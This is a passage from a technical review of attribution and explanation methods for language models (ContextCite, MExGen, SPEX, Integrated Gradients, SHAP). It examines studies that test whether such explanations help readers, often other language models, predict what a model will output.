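A large drop in that probability doesn't show what the model would write instead of the original response. The scores also measure only the effect of removing a sentence, not of rewording or adding one.

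### Fitting a simple function to the outputs

ContextCite selects sentences at random, keeping each with probability 1/2. It runs the model on each selection, converts the probability p of the original response to log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear function to the results. This resembles LIME on present and absent features, but doesn't give extra weight to copies close to the original. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting method pushes most of the linear function's weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

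In one example, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the variation, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

MExGen, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the number of model runs by working in stages. It can score the sentences first, then split only the highest-scoring sentence into words and score those. It can compute the scores with a version of SHAP.

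All these scores treat each part of the text separately, which doesn't work when words change each other's meaning. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing "never" makes the review negative, but methods that score single words treat both "never" and "fails" as positive. The table shows how this happens, using invented outputs.

| Words kept | Model's output | Best linear fit |
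|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only "never" | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only "fails" | −2 | −0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 |

The linear fit gives each word a score of +1. The sign correctly predicts that removing one word lowers the output, but the output falls by 4, not 1. The scores also imply that removing both words lowers the output more than removing one, when it actually lowers it less.

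SPEX adds terms for combinations of words:

predicted output = sum over chosen sets of words of (coefficient × sign)

The sign is +1 if an even number of the words in the set are missing and −1 if an odd number are. In the example, the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty set, 0.5 for each single word and 1.5 for the pair, and they reproduce all four outputs. The pair has the largest coefficient because the meaning depends mainly on whether the two words appear together.

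A text of n words has 2ⁿ such sets, so SPEX relies on most of the coefficients being close to zero. It removes words in patterns structured like an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the important sets without checking every one. With Kang and colleagues' settings, a text of 1,000 words still takes tens of thousands of model runs.

### Predicting the effect of new removals

Researchers test these methods by removing new random selections of the text and comparing the predicted outputs with the real ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score. For each selection, they add up the attribution scores of the sentences that remain, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means the attribution puts the selections in the right order, though it may still get the sizes of the effects wrong.

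Kang and colleagues use a stricter measure that takes the sizes into account:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean)

In the "never fails" example, the linear fit has a rank correlation of 0.33 and an R² of 0.18. Kang and colleagues calculated R² on 10,000 random removals per text, for film reviews and two sets of reading questions. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), ran SPEX until R² passed 0.9, then kept only the largest coefficients. Around 200 coefficients often predicted the outputs about as well as a much larger set. This compresses the model's behaviour well, but few people could use a list of 200 combinations to answer a question.

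A method can do well on both measures and still mispredict the effect of deleting a single sentence, because a random selection leaves out about half the text. For example, if two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, but a linear fit over all selections gives both a positive score.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also points out that the fitted function scores only the parts of the example it was fitted to. Each new passage or response therefore needs a new fit.

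### Integrated Gradients and removals inside a network

Gradient-based scores take less computation than measuring removal effects, and one experiment compared the two inside language models. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models accounts of moral disputes, with and without a line in which the user suggests that the account's author is in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit a model's internal activity at each token so that the model would respond as if someone had added or deleted that line.

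They then scored each edit's contribution with Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline, in this case no edits. To check the scores, they switched off one edit at a time and measured the effect on the model's output.

For each response, Im and colleagues tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores added some information. However, taking half of the edits from the top of the ranking makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation was lower across all tokens, which they attribute mainly to noise among the many edits with scores near zero.

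Integrated Gradients did much better here than when Bilodeau and colleagues used it to predict directions. One likely reason is that switching off an edit sets it to zero, which is also its value in the baseline. The method still doesn't match the test exactly, because the path to the baseline shrinks all the edits together, while the test removes only one. The experiment also changed internal activity, so its results don't show what would happen if a user deleted a word from her prompt.

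### Predicting the answer to another question

A reader may be unable to use attribution scores even when they match removal effects well. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with the counterfactual simulation protocol, in which a reader sees one output and its explanation and predicts another output. The reader was a language model, GPT-5-mini.

The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions about them. Both questions in a pair concern the same passage, which doesn't always contain the answer. Three target models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered every question. The reader saw the first question and the target model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

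Hong and Roth used a fixed template to turn MExGen's attributions into sentences. For example, when one model correctly answered that Arthur Woolf patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, the explanation either quoted the sentence that the model "mainly relies on" or gave "Arthur" as the most important token. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence more fluently. The target models also generated their own explanations, either by justifying an answer afterwards or by reasoning step by step before giving it.

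The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the reader's prediction exactly matched the target model's answer.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
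| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

MExGen's scores measure how removing parts of the passage affects the model's first answer. This test instead keeps the passage the same and changes the question, so the gains from the top sentence are weaker evidence for attribution than they appear. A test that matched the scores would have the reader predict how the model would answer the first question with the top sentence removed.

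The quoted sentence may have helped for the simpler reason that it gives the reader part of the passage. Hong and Roth's prompts to the reader contain the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage from which the target model will answer the second question. The reader can look for that answer in the quoted sentence without learning anything about how the model works.

Other results fit this interpretation. A single token, which contains almost none of the passage, didn't help. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The rewritten explanations were based on the same evidence but left out details. In the Woolf example, the original sentence mentions his 1804 invention, which reduced heating and cooling in engines, but the rewritten version doesn't, so a reader couldn't use it to answer a question about that invention.

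However, access to the text can't explain everything. Adding the top token to the top sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, even though the reader still had the whole sentence. The exact wording of an explanation seems to affect this reader a lot.

### The random-sentence control

Text selected by MExGen helped the reader more than randomly chosen text, which Hong and Roth tested only for Llama. Randomly chosen sentences from the passage raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average over three draws, compared with 16.9 for MExGen's top sentence. For a sentence combined with a token, the gains were 4.0 points with random choices and 8.9 with MExGen's.

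The control doesn't show that the reader learned from the attribution what the model relied on. Answers in SQuAD are phrases copied from the passage, so the top sentence is probably often the one that contains the answer. If question writers tended to write several questions about the same sentence, that sentence would also be more likely than a random one to answer the second question. Searching the passage for the model's first answer would find it without any attribution. A control that used this search, or that let the reader see the whole passage in both conditions, would show whether the attribution helped by revealing what the model relied on or only by supplying a sentence likely to answer the second question.

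The size of the gain also depends on the reader. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the top sentence improved predictions for Llama by only 3.9 points. Given that sentence, the two readers agreed in 40% of cases on whether Llama would answer the question or say it had no answer. Hong and Roth did not repeat the random-sentence control with DeepSeek-R1, so it isn't clear whether any of the 3.9 points came from the attribution.

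They also trained a smaller student model to imitate each target model, with and without the explanations in its training data. When answering new questions, the student saw the passage but no explanation. For Llama and Mistral, training on the templated attributions changed the student's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.1 points, while training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The student had a different task from the reader, so these results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, but they provide no evidence that the attributions teach a student anything lasting about the target model.

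### Reasoning that works for other models

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gains, including when DeepSeek-R1 was the reader (17.9 points for Llama). To test whether the reasoning revealed something specific to each model, Hong and Roth gave the reader one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers.

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
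|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
| Qwen | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning worked best, but reasoning from the other two gave 87% to 94% of the same gain on average. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something the models share, probably the passage. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the reader predicted that the model would answer 1890. Given reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the reader correctly predicted that the model would find no answer.

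This information helps predict an answer, but any competent summary of the passage could provide it. The small advantage of a model's own reasoning over another model's is better evidence of insight into that model. No similar test has swapped attributions between models, so it is unknown how much of their gain is specific to a model.

### SHAP values and written summaries

Another experiment used a what-if question closer to those about credit applications. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model made of many decision trees to forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Its nine features were the consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, they simultaneously changed the three features with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising or lowering a past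 week's consumption by 25%. Readers then predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5% of the original.

The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. They always saw the feature values, the SHAP values and the model's overall accuracy. In one condition they also saw a plain-English summary of the SHAP values, written by the same two language models.

The predictions were correct 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% of the time with the summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing at random among the three options would be right 33.3% of the time, but always answering "higher" would have been right 46.7% of the time, because the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks. With only 60 weeks, the SHAP condition's advantage over always answering "higher" could easily be due to chance.

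Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the summaries added little because the SHAP values already contain the information about direction. Their experiment can't support this, since it had no condition without SHAP values. A reader could also guess from general knowledge that higher consumption in recent weeks leads to a higher forecast. And the earlier proofs show that the sign of a SHAP value need not match the direction of the effect.

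They did compare readers with and without SHAP values on another task, judging the size of a forecast's error. Accuracy was 35.8% without SHAP values and 38.3% with them, and the differences between conditions were not significant. In a further test of this task, some readers received a summary written for a different week, and their accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly from those of readers with the correct summary. A fluent explanation can therefore make a language model more confident even when the explanation describes the wrong case.

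### Language models in place of people

Language models are cheap to use as readers and don't tire, but they may use explanations differently from people. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), gave people and language models the same kind of task. Both groups predicted a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, with and without the model's own explanation of its original answer.

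The 28 people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Among language-model readers, a stronger model gained about 15 percentage points on average and a weaker one about 30. These averages also cover explanations from two models that the people did not see, so the comparison is not exact. On the questions people answered, a language model's prediction matched theirs about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if both guessed independently.

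Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model was right 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than random guessing. It could decline to predict, and if that counted as a wrong answer, an explanation could raise its accuracy just by making it predict more often.

A gain of 10 to 17 points for GPT-5-mini is therefore weak evidence that a person would benefit from the same attribution. A person might also benefit from an explanation that does not help a language model, by noticing something in it that the model does not use.

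### Models' own explanations when the reader has the full prompt

The gains from explanations largely disappear in a study where readers can see the target model's full input. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in language models' responses to prompts, most of them from real conversations. They then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters a and b, it did so in 1 of 30.

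Each edit gives a what-if question with a measured answer. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. Readers saw the original conversation, with or without the target model's own explanation of its response, and predicted which edits would change the behaviour.

These accounts did not help any of the five language models that served as readers, for either target model. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the target models on the results of earlier investigations to produce better accounts. The new accounts helped weak readers but hurt strong ones, because the accounts made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong readers could already predict well from the conversation alone.

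This result supports the suspicion that much of the gain in Hong and Roth's later study came from access to the passage. Karvonen and colleagues also differed from Hong and Roth in choosing unusual behaviour, which may be harder to explain than ordinary answers to reading questions, and in using target models that did not reason step by step before responding. They contrast their finding with work by Mayne and colleagues, who found that models' own explanations did help readers predict how the models would classify tables of features.

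Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none improved predictions. For Gemma, a reader with only the conversation ranked a true claim above a false one 81.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% to 81.2% with the tools. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour. But when Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool, they found that its output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

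They did not test methods that attribute outputs by removing parts of the text. Their rules would have excluded these methods, because a method that can edit the prompt and rerun the model could try the edit in question directly.
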